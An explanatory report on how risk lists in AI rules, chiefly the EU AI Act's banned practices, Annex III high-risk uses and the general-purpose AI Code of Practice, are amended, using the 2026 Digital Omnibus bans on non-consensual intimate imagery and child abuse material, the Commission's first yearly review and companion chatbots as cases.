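# How risk domains are added to or removed from AI regulations and codes of practice

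## What are the risk lists in AI rules, and what changes when an entry is added or removed?

Most laws and codes on artificial intelligence (AI) name particular risks, uses or practices and attach duties or tests to them, rather than regulating the technology as a whole. These named items form a risk list, and each broad kind of hazard on it, such as cyber offence or loss of control over a model, is a risk domain. Companies use the list to learn what they must test before a release, and regulators use it to learn what they may ask about. If a hazard is on no list, it is often unclear whether anyone must look for it.

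The European Union has the most elaborate lists. Its AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, bans some practices outright in Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, since an amendment of July 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Annex III lists uses that stay legal but carry heavy obligations. It groups them under eight areas, such as employment and education, with specific use cases in each, such as software that sorts job applications.

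The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. Providers of the most capable ones must manage "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the definition as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, and can spread at scale. That is too broad for a company to design a test from. The concrete list is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that 13 independent experts wrote with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

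### One entry at work: cyber offence

The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists four specified systemic risks, which every signatory with a model in scope must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The cyber entry in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models that enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can fall under it by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, for instance by automating the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

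Take a signatory that is about to release a new model. Because cyber offence is on the list, the company cannot decide that the subject has nothing to do with its product. It has to work through the following steps:

1. It writes scenarios in which the model contributes to a serious attack.
2. It gathers outside information and runs state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for behaviour nobody expected.
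3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
4. It compares the result, with a safety margin, against measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

The company sends its reasoning and results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The company sets out the tiers in its framework, the document that states which severe risks it tracks and how it manages them. It must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

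If cyber offence were removed from the list, signatories would still have to search for unlisted systemic risks, starting from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), and to consider offensive cyber capabilities as a source of risk. A careful company would probably still identify cyber offence as a systemic risk, but that would be its own judgement. It could decide that the risk is not systemic for its model, and it could use other criteria for acceptable risk if it found capability tiers unsuitable. Signatories have neither option for the four risks now on the list. Incident reporting would stay the same because that duty depends on the harm, not the list. A signatory would still have five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted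 critical infrastructure.

Listing a risk in the Code mainly means that the company no longer decides whether the risk counts or whether to set measurable limits for it. The listing alone does not determine whether the company has any duties for that risk.

The legal duties come from Article 55 of the Act, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the models. They apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the Safety and Security chapter alone. Meta is not listed. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means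 of compliance", according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal.

CSET overstates the effect of signing the Code when it says that signing creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a signatory complies. Under Article 55, this presumption comes from European harmonised standards, and Samwald and colleagues wrote in the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

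The AI Office has been able to penalise failure only since 2 August 2026, when it gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, The Brussels Times reported. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have a further year, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Fines are capped at 3% of global annual turnover for most breaches of the Act and 7% for banned practices (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Because the Code is voluntary, a fine in the cyber case would be for breaching Article 55.

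### The lists side by side

Outside the EU, California defines catastrophic risk in a 2025 law, SB 53. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models, but neither works from a list that a legislature wrote.

| List | What it names | Legal force | Who wrote it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
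| Article 5, EU AI Act | Nine banned practices | Binding | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Parliament and Council |
| Annex III, EU AI Act | High-risk use cases under eight area headings | Binding, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | The Commission for use cases; Parliament and Council for area headings |
| Specified systemic risks, the Code | Four risks from the most advanced models | Voluntary, as a way to meet binding duties | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | The AI Office can organise a revision; no fixed timetable |
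| Catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 | Mass casualties or very large damage, by a few named routes | Binding, with civil penalties | State legislature | State legislature |
| UK AISI testing programme | Domains of the institute's choosing | None | The institute | The institute and its ministry |
| US CAISI testing programme | Domains of the centre's choosing | None | The centre | The centre and the Commerce Department |

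In the last column, a legislative amendment is a change to the law itself, made by the legislature that passed it. A delegated act is an EU measure by which the Commission amends non-essential parts of a law on its own. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. They have three months to object, according to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, and either can extend that period by three more.

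A review clause obliges a body to reconsider part of a law by a set date or at set intervals, but does not necessarily give that body the power to change anything. The clause on the European Commission's *Article 112* page requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and Article 5 need amending. The Commission can follow up on Annex III with a delegated act on use cases, but on Article 5 it can only report its findings and propose a new law, as its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states.

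One hazard can have a different status on each list, so whether it is regulated depends on which list is meant. During the Commission's first yearly review, one member state suggested that a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware might belong in Article 5. The Commission thought that other EU legislation covered the danger well enough and marked the idea for further monitoring. Cyber offence has been on the Code's list since July 2025 but is still absent from the list of bans. The lists can differ without being inconsistent because a ban on a type of product and a duty to assess a capable model serve different purposes.

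### Risks, developers and meanings

Three kinds of change get reported as a tightening or loosening of AI rules. One is a change in which risks are on the list, such as the July 2026 amendment that added the ninth ban.

Regulators can also change which developers the rules cover without changing the list. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and urged the European Commission to update it or find better criteria. The Commission has since put the threshold under review. If it rose, a company that dropped out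 of scope would no longer have to test for any of the four specified risks. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The third kind of change is in how people interpret an entry whose wording stays the same. For example, the Code does not settle whether a thousand small automated break-ins would add up to a "large-scale sophisticated" cyber-attack. Where the risk appendix is in doubt, signatories are to interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Regulators can also issue guidelines, as the Commission did for the banned practices in February 2025. Guidelines need no vote in Parliament, so this is often the quickest of the three changes, but it is also the weakest because guidelines can only interpret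 words already on the list.

The three overlap somewhat. For example, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. These guidelines are interpretation in form, but they affect who must comply. The sensible test is to ask what a given company must do differently the day after the change, and why.

### Five dates

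To say that a rule responded quickly or slowly, one has to fix where the clock starts and stops. Five dates serve for this:

1. Hazard recognised: the earliest public evidence that the danger is real, such as an incident or a published test result.
2. Change proposed: the day on which a body that can start the procedure publishes the change it wants.
3. Change adopted: the day on which the responsible body formally makes the change (the adoption date).
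4. Change applicable: the day from which the change binds anyone (the application date).
5. First enforcement: the day on which an authority first uses its powers against someone under the new entry.

Of the five dates, the date of recognition is the least certain, because the other four are recorded in documents. Specialists may have warned of a risk for years before an incident convinces anyone else, and a critic of the regulators will pick an earlier date than the regulators would.

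A new ban can take months to apply after it is adopted, even when lawmakers consider it urgent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes an "urgent need" for an explicit ban on so-called nudification apps. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, so in October 2026 it is law but does not yet bind anyone.

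A rule can also apply before anyone can enforce it. The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them started only on 2 August 2026, a year and a half later. The sequence was somewhat shorter for the cyber entry. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, the underlying duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could act on them a year after that. These are the earliest dates on which enforcement was possible. The first case may come much later, or never if companies comply, so a late first case is weak evidence that the regulator is slow.

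### Ways of retiring an entry

Removals are harder to observe than additions because few entries are deleted from the lists. The Commission can delete a use case from Annex III by delegated act if it demonstrates that the use no longer poses a high risk and that deletion would not lower the overall level of protection.

Narrowing an entry keeps it on the list but reduces what it covers. The Omnibus did this by redefining "safety component", a term on which the high-risk status of many systems depends. Under the new definition, an AI system that only assists users or optimises performance is not a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated product. As a result, some systems that might have counted as high-risk no longer do. The legislators said the old wording was unclear and risked stretching the category beyond what the dangers justified.

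Postponement leaves the text in place but delays when it applies. The Omnibus moved the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. During the 16-month delay for Annex III uses, being on the list has little practical effect. Parliament and Council pointed to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. That is a reasonable ground for postponement, but until the duties apply, they do not protect people whom a faulty hiring system rejects.

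The last way is neglect, in which the entry stays on paper but nobody acts on it. In May 2026, 15 months after the first bans began to apply, the Commission noted that member states were still designating the authorities meant to enforce them. This slow start doesn't prove neglect, but it takes outsiders a long time to tell the two apart. Neglect is even easier in a testing programme without a statutory list, because an institute can stop repeating a test. No procedure obliges it to announce the decision, so there may be no adoption date to record, and an observer has to infer the change from results that stop appearing.

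## By what steps can the EU change its lists of high-risk uses and banned practices?

The Commission can add, reword or delete a high-risk use case in Annex III by delegated act. Adding a new area heading to Annex III or making any change to the banned practices in Article 5 requires a legislative amendment. The Commission must review the bans every year and the headings every four years.

| Change | Instrument | Test | Review due |
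|---|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a use case in Annex III | Delegated act | The use falls in one of the eight areas, and its risk at least equals that of listed uses | Yearly |
| Delete a use case | Delegated act | The use no longer poses a high risk, and overall protection does not fall | Yearly |
| Add or extend an area heading | Legislative amendment | None that binds the legislature | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
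| Add, change or delete a ban in Article 5 | Legislative amendment | None that binds the legislature | Yearly |

### What the Commission must show to add a use case

In its first yearly review of the lists, in May 2026, the European Commission explained the two conditions that Article 7 sets for adding or modifying a high-risk use. The system's intended use must fall within one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, or justice and democratic processes. The system must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that posed by the uses already on the list.

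To meet the risk condition, the Commission must show that the new use is about as dangerous as those already on the list. It doesn't have to decide how much risk is too much, because Parliament and the Council did that when they wrote the original list. It must consider, among other things, what the system is for, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. The Commission has some freedom in weighing these criteria, but it says the risk must be demonstrable, and that new technology or public concern is not enough.

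AI cameras that detect traffic offences met the condition on area, because they belong to law enforcement, but failed the other condition. The Commission decided against listing them mainly because traffic offences are usually administrative matters, with milder consequences than criminal ones. It compared the cameras with the law-enforcement uses already on the list, not with the whole annex. If it keeps to that method, a new use could have to pose more risk to be listed in some areas than in others.

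A comparative test works best for hazards that resemble those already listed, because there is little evidence to compare when a hazard is new. The criteria include potential harm, so the Commission does not have to wait until people are hurt. But when it considered AI tools for independent learning, it counted the absence of recorded incidents against listing them. The case for listing a hazard is therefore weaker before it appears in incident reports, even if specialists are already worried about it.

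### Why new areas and new bans need a law

A delegated act can only change the uses listed within the eight existing high-risk areas, so covering a hazard outside them requires a legislative amendment. Article 112, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a report on whether areas need to be added or widened by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

These dates are deadlines for considering the question. Under the same article, the Commission must also propose amendments to the Act "if necessary", with no date attached, so it could propose a ninth area at any time. But it has no duty to consider one until 2028, and it left the headings out of its first yearly review for that reason.

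The European Commission assesses the bans in Article 5 every year, but the Act has no equivalent of Article 7 for them, so the Commission inferred its own criteria from the purpose of the law. It considers proposing a change only if a practice that no current ban covers undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and if other EU legislation leaves a gap. Parliament and the Council can ignore these criteria when they amend the Act.

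Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union helps to explain the split. It allows the legislature to delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law. Parliament and the Council could plausibly treat adding one more kind of hiring software to the high-risk list as non-essential, but it would be difficult to treat a ban on a whole practice that way.

A legislative amendment can be fairly quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. Amendments probably can't go much faster than that, because the negotiators were working to a hard deadline. Without the Omnibus, the Annex III duties would have started on 2 August 2026. The AI Act itself took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its adoption in June 2024.

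### A delegated act, step by step

1. The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts from the member states. It usually also invites public comments for four weeks. The Act sets no time limit for this stage.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. This is the adoption date, but the change is not yet in force.
3. The objection period starts at notification and lasts three months, or six if either institution extends it. Under Article 290, an objection needs a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. They can block the act but not rewrite it.
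4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both institutions tell the Commission that they will not object.

The current wording of Article 97, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a delegated act under Article 7 enter into force only after the objection period ends or Parliament and the Council both waive it. The Commission therefore cannot speed this up on its own. Some other EU laws have an urgent procedure that lets a delegated act take effect at once, while Parliament and the Council keep the right to object afterwards, but Article 97 does not.

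The first yearly review led to no delegated act on Annex III, so there is no completed case from which to measure how long the process takes. The table adds the periods set by law to rough estimates for the stages that have no set period.

| Stage | Shortest plausible time | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | None | 12 months | The Commission may already have the evidence; the first yearly review ran from May 2025 to May 2026 |
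| Drafting and consultation | 2 months | 6 months | Estimate |
| Objection period | 1 month | 3 months | An early waiver (estimate), or the standard legal period |
| Total | 3 months | 21 months | An extension adds up to 3 months |

Gathering evidence usually takes the most time, and no procedural reform of Article 97 would shorten it. The Commission doesn't have to wait for a yearly review before it uses its power, but the first review gives some idea of the pace. The review's analysis of incident databases only ran to 31 May 2025, almost a year before the report came out.

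On these estimates, a typical delegated act would take about nine months from the first draft, roughly as long as the Omnibus took from proposal to entry into force. The main advantage of a delegated act may therefore be predictability. The Commission controls the text and knows the deadline for the other institutions to respond, whereas a legislative proposal can stall for years or be amended.

### The five-year limit and the 2026 amendments

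Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the power to amend Annex III for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before the period ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, or by about the start of May 2029.

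Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation normally takes effect the day after it is published in the Official Journal, and use cases the Commission has already added would stay on the list.

Article 112 requires the Commission to carry out the yearly reviews only until the same delegation of power ends. If Parliament or the Council let it lapse, the duty to review the Article 5 bans each year would end too, even though the Commission needs no delegated power to propose a ban. This may be an accident of drafting. The Commission would still have to evaluate the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and every four years afterwards.

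Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Omnibus, did not change Articles 7 or 112. It rewrote three paragraphs of Article 97 because it gave the Commission two more delegated powers, but it kept the same periods for Annex III. One power lets the Commission limit duties that product-safety law already covers, and the other lets it update a list of categories used when authorities designate the bodies that check AI systems. Neither lets it change the use cases in Annex III.

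The Omnibus affected the lists more through its new application dates. If the Commission added a use case tomorrow and Parliament and the Council waived their objections, the duties would still not apply until 2 December 2027, so a fast delegated act would for now only give companies early notice. Under the amended Article 111, the duties would cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changed significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

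### Is it harder to remove a use case than to add one?

The procedure for deleting a use case is the same as for adding one, including the objection period and possible waiver, so any difference must be in the tests. The removal test in Article 7(3) covers both the risk of the use and the overall level of protection under EU law.

For example, studies might find little discrimination in software that sorts job applications several years after the duties begin. The technology might have become safe, or the duties might be working because providers test their data and employers supervise the results. In the second case, deleting the entry could bring the discrimination back. The condition on overall protection is meant to prevent this mistake, but it also makes deletion difficult, since removing a duty that does any good will usually lower protection somewhat. The case for removal would be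 clearest if another EU law had come to provide equivalent safeguards.

Addition is harder in one respect, because the Commission can delete any use case on the list but can add one only within the eight areas. But for a use that clearly belongs to one of those areas, removal looks harder. The Commission has to show that the use's risk matches that of existing entries to add it, but has to show both that the risk has fallen and that nobody would lose protection overall to remove it later.

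This asymmetry favours caution. A reasonable argument for it is that people can lose a job or a benefit without knowing why if a use is missing from the list, whereas a needless entry costs companies money. The opposing argument is that a list that grows more easily than it shrinks will collect outdated entries, which may make lawmakers hesitate to add new ones. But the conditions for removal bind only the Commission. Parliament and the Council can amend the law to delete an entry without meeting either condition, or they can narrow or postpone the duties, as they did in the Omnibus. Companies that want lighter rules therefore have more reason to lobby for a new law than for a delegated act.

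### Companion and mental-support chatbots

AI companions are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Mental-support chatbots offer emotional guidance, and their makers often present them as wellbeing tools so that they do not count as medical devices. During the first yearly review, one member state asked whether self-help chatbots of this kind should be high-risk. Respondents to the public consultation repeatedly mentioned both types of chatbot.

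The European Commission answered that existing law already covers some of these chatbots. A chatbot marketed for treating a specific mental health condition would probably fall under the EU's medical device rules. The most harmful products might breach the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. A chatbot that recognises emotions may already be high-risk, because emotion recognition is a listed use under biometrics. Providers will also have to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. The Commission concluded that most of the remaining self-help chatbots fit none of the use cases in Annex III. It wanted to see how the existing rules worked in practice before considering an amendment, and it planned to collect evidence "in the coming years".

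The lack of a matching use case does not by itself prevent a delegated act, since Article 7 allows the Commission to add use cases. However, a new use case must fall within an existing area. The nearest is perhaps essential services, since it could be argued that mental health support is such a service. But the uses now listed there mostly concern who receives something, such as welfare benefits, insurance or emergency help, and a chatbot that comforts a lonely person does not decide whether anyone gets care. The Commission has not ruled on this question, but covering most companion chatbots would probably require a new area, and therefore a legislative amendment. If the Commission waited for the 2028 review and the amendment then moved as fast as the Omnibus did, it would enter into force around April 2029.

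Annex III also classifies systems by their intended purpose, so an entry for companion apps could leave out general assistants marketed for work, study and search. Many people confide in these assistants too, and the emotional effect on users might be much the same.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asked where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The Commission would face the same problem when comparing risks under Article 7. An investigator can count the applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool, but dependency builds up over months of conversation and is difficult to separate from the loneliness that led someone to the chatbot. The evidence for listing companion chatbots may therefore arrive late even if the harm is serious.

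On 17 September 2026, less than four months after the review, the Commission proposed a separate law. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes the law's purpose as protecting minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Roeingh reported that providers of AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would extend to general conversational chatbots, which would close much of the gap left by Annex III's reliance on intended purpose. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that chatbots could no longer play the part of "human friends" to minors.

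Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children* reports that the companion functions would also have to be off by default for users under 18. The National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* also describes duties on testing, monitoring and parental control, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's cap for most breaches. Chatbots limited to specialised functions, such as some customer-service tools, would not count as general conversational chatbots.

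A separate law avoids both conditions in Article 7, so the Commission does not have to fit companions into one of the eight areas or show that they are as risky as hiring software. But Parliament and the Council must agree on the whole text, and the proposal binds nobody until they do. The proposal also covers only minors, so an adult who becomes dependent on a companion would still have only the partial protections that the Commission described in May.

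Mondaq traced the proposal to the recommendations of a special panel on child safety online and to growing political demand for child protection, so it was not a product of the yearly review. AI companions reached a legislative proposal quickly because they were part of child protection, a larger and more popular subject. A hazard without similar political support would have to rely on the procedures in the AI Act.

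Those procedures also advanced slightly when the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the Act, met on 16 November 2026. The AI Office presented subjects on which it wanted advice, and members chose between discussing AI companions and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The groups reported their conclusions to the full meeting, but the Commission's account does not include them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described both subjects as possible work streams, so formal advice on companions may not follow.

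The second yearly assessment of Annex III and Article 5 is due in 2026. The Commission has said it will pay particular attention to the subjects it flagged in the first review, including AI companions. Before it recommends a change to either list, the Commission considers whether other EU laws already address the risk, so it will have another reason to wait if the KIDS Act is still under negotiation then. That reason would be weaker for risks to adults, because the proposal's companion rules do not cover them.

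## What has the EU changed on those lists so far?

Between August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and December 2026, the EU added two banned practices to Article 5 and removed none. It left the list of use cases in Annex III unchanged. Parliament and the Council made both additions in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, which also moved AI in machinery to a lighter regime and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission published its first yearly review of the lists in May 2026, two weeks after the negotiators had agreed on the new bans.

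One ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission presents them as a single ban, which is presumably why its public list has nine entries rather than ten.

### The first yearly review

The European Commission used three kinds of evidence for its report of 20 May 2026. One was the views of member states, which it gathered between 13 May and 5 June 2025 through working groups of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. Most governments present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Seven wrote that they saw no need to change Annex III. They argued mainly that it was too early to judge, because nobody was enforcing the bans yet and the high-risk duties had not started.

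The Commission also asked about the lists in a public consultation on the high-risk rules, which ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% wanted additions to Annex III. The Commission counted anyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the remaining respondents were not necessarily content.

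For evidence of actual harm, the Commission turned to the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. This is a database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that uses AI to collect incidents, mostly from news coverage. It held 3,791 incidents for the period from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, which the Commission sorted as follows:

- Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.
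- About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving cars.
- Some were unlabelled deepfakes, which the Act's transparency rules address.
- Some were hypothetical risks that had not yet harmed anyone, and the Commission set these aside.
- About 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, got a closer look. Two thirds of these related to the bans and one third to the high-risk areas.

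The Commission's clearest finding was that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover systems that make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. It reasoned that these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour, and the same reasoning applied to systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission called this a "potential regulatory gap" that needed further analysis, but it did not propose a ban.

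It marked several other subjects for monitoring, besides the companion chatbots discussed above:

| Subject | List concerned | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition in migration control | Article 5 | No evidence so far that high-risk duties are too weak |
| Addictive design and interfaces that trick users | Article 5 | Existing bans cover the worst cases, and consumer and platform law may cover others |
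| Scams and financial fraud | Article 5 | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Political disinformation | Annex III | Belongs to a listed area but fits no use case clearly |
| Tenant screening, access to telecoms and utilities, more types of insurance | Annex III | Guidelines should clarify what the list covers before any amendment |
| Debt collection | Annex III | More data needed on use and harm |
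| Permits for firearms, explosives or driving | Annex III | Scant evidence that the risk is high enough |

### The proposal to ban malware tools

One member state suggested a malware ban aimed at tools that could damage critical infrastructure, expose databases or threaten fundamental rights. The European Commission answered that existing EU law seemed sufficient, and gave the Cyber Solidarity Act and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems as examples.

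This answer has some basis, because the 2013 directive requires member states to punish people who make or sell hacking tools if they intend them for an attack. But a prosecutor has to prove that intent, whereas a ban in Article 5 could also cover a supplier who ignored an obvious risk of misuse. Elsewhere in the report, the Commission accepted that other laws approach AI practices from different angles and might not deal with the whole risk, but it did not explain why that concern didn't apply to malware.

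Parliament and the Council treated sexual deepfakes differently. They banned the systems even though they acknowledged in the European Union's final Omnibus text that the conduct may also be a crime. So an overlap with criminal law does not rule out a new ban. A malware ban would be harder to draft, because security researchers write attack code to test defences and would need an exception. The Commission did not get as far as considering this difficulty.

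### How much weight the review can bear

The Commission probably wrote most of the report well before the Omnibus deal. The incident data were almost a year old when the report came out. The Commission wrote that it could evaluate the bans properly only after they had applied for at least a year, but by publication they had applied for more than 15 months. It also described the Omnibus as still under negotiation, which was not wrong, since Parliament and the Council had yet to vote formally. But its footnote on the high-risk dates described an arrangement that the negotiators had already replaced.

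Excluding hypothetical incidents is a more serious limit for rare and severe hazards. Investigators can count the steady flow of complaints about a flawed facial recognition system, but a tool that could help someone disable a power grid may produce no incidents until the first disaster. If the Commission looks only at harm that has occurred or was reasonably likely to occur, it will tend to find rare and severe hazards late.

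Relying on news coverage creates a different bias. Journalists write about deepfakes of well-known people, but a tenant rejected by a screening system may never learn that AI was involved. The European Commission acknowledged that the database was incomplete and not fully verified, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that the summaries were often too short to classify. It therefore described many of its findings in terms such as "a considerable number" instead of figures.

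Without enforcement, member states had no cases to report, and the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Waiting for experience before changing a new law is reasonable, but the review mostly shows that evidence was missing, so it only weakly supports the view that the lists are complete.

The Commission has promised to publish the findings of its 2026 assessment once it finishes, but has not given a date. If the Commission takes as long as it did for the first assessment, the report may not appear until 2027.

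### How the new bans became law

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025, written to simplify the AI Act, included no ban on sexual deepfakes. Several respondents to the consultation that closed in July had already warned the Commission about AI systems that generate nude images.

Around the turn of the year, people on the social network X used its chatbot Grok to digitally undress women and, in some cases, children in photographs, which caused a public outcry in many countries. The scandal very likely helped put the ban on the agenda. The main evidence is the timing, because Parliament and the Council cited only the spread of "nudification" apps in their reasons and named no company or incident.

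The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amendments it adopted on 26 March, added a ban covering realistic images and videos, made without consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. This version exempted companies with effective safety measures and had no separate clause on child sexual abuse material.

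The negotiators agreed on a broader text on 6 May, and the member states' permanent representatives confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new text also covered audio and added the ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
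|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus, without the bans | – |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts amendments with a ban on intimate imagery | 127 |
| 6 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on both bans | 41 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the text | 41 |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves the text | 13 |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign (adoption date) | 9 |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal | 16 |
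| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force | 3 |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans apply (application date) | 128 |

Counting from 26 March, the EU took 104 days to adopt the bans, and they applied after 251 days. About half of the 251 days came after the law had entered into force, which gave companies time to prepare. 26 March is a better starting point than the Commission's proposal, which came 378 days before the bans applied but did not contain them.

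The period before 26 March was just as long. The consultation closed on 18 July 2025, 251 days before Parliament adopted its amendments. The EU therefore took about eight months to turn a documented warning into a legislative text, and another eight to make that text binding. Counting from an earlier complaint would make the first period longer, since people had complained about such apps for years.

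The bans also benefited from being added to a bill already under negotiation, which the institutions wanted to finish before 2 August. A separate bill would have needed its own Commission proposal, and the other institutions would have had less reason to hurry. The timeline is therefore good evidence that the EU can add a ban quickly when a suitable bill is available, but much weaker evidence of how long a ban would take otherwise.

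### What the new bans cover

A general image generator can produce harmless pictures and abusive ones, so Parliament and the Council had to decide when its provider is responsible. Under the European Union's final text, a provider may not supply a system in either of these cases:

1. The system is intended to generate the prohibited material.
2. The system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures.

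The second case matters most for general-purpose products. Safety measures could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They must match the state of the art and measurably reduce the likelihood of misuse. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, as far as is reasonable given the system and how it was released.

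A person or company using a system breaks the ban only if they use it in order to make such material, so accidental output does not count. The ban on intimate imagery does not cover cartoonish pictures, content made with the depicted person's explicit consent, or edits that do not expose more of the body. Authorities and testers can still generate child abuse material for legitimate investigations or safety tests where national law allows it.

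This approach could be useful for other hazards. The original bans mostly target a practice, such as social scoring, and a company can comply by not engaging in it. The new bans require a company whose product has many legitimate uses to prevent one particular use. A ban on malware systems would probably have to work similarly, because the coding skills that help an attacker also help an ordinary programmer.

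The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so it was not yet enforcing the bans.

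National authorities and the AI Office both enforce the bans, and people can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on the bans were still a draft, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they knew how the Commission would finally interpret terms such as "reasonable and adequate".

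### Did the review lead to the bans?

The published report cannot have led to the bans. Parliament adopted its version 55 days before the report came out, and the negotiators reached their deal 14 days before. In the report, the Commission described the gap that the ban would close but didn't mention the agreed ban.

The work behind the report might have had some influence, because the Commission takes part in negotiations on EU laws and its officials had the consultation responses and incident data long before May 2026. They may have shared what they knew. But Parliament and the Council did not cite the review's findings in their reasons, and no public negotiating document shows that they relied on them.

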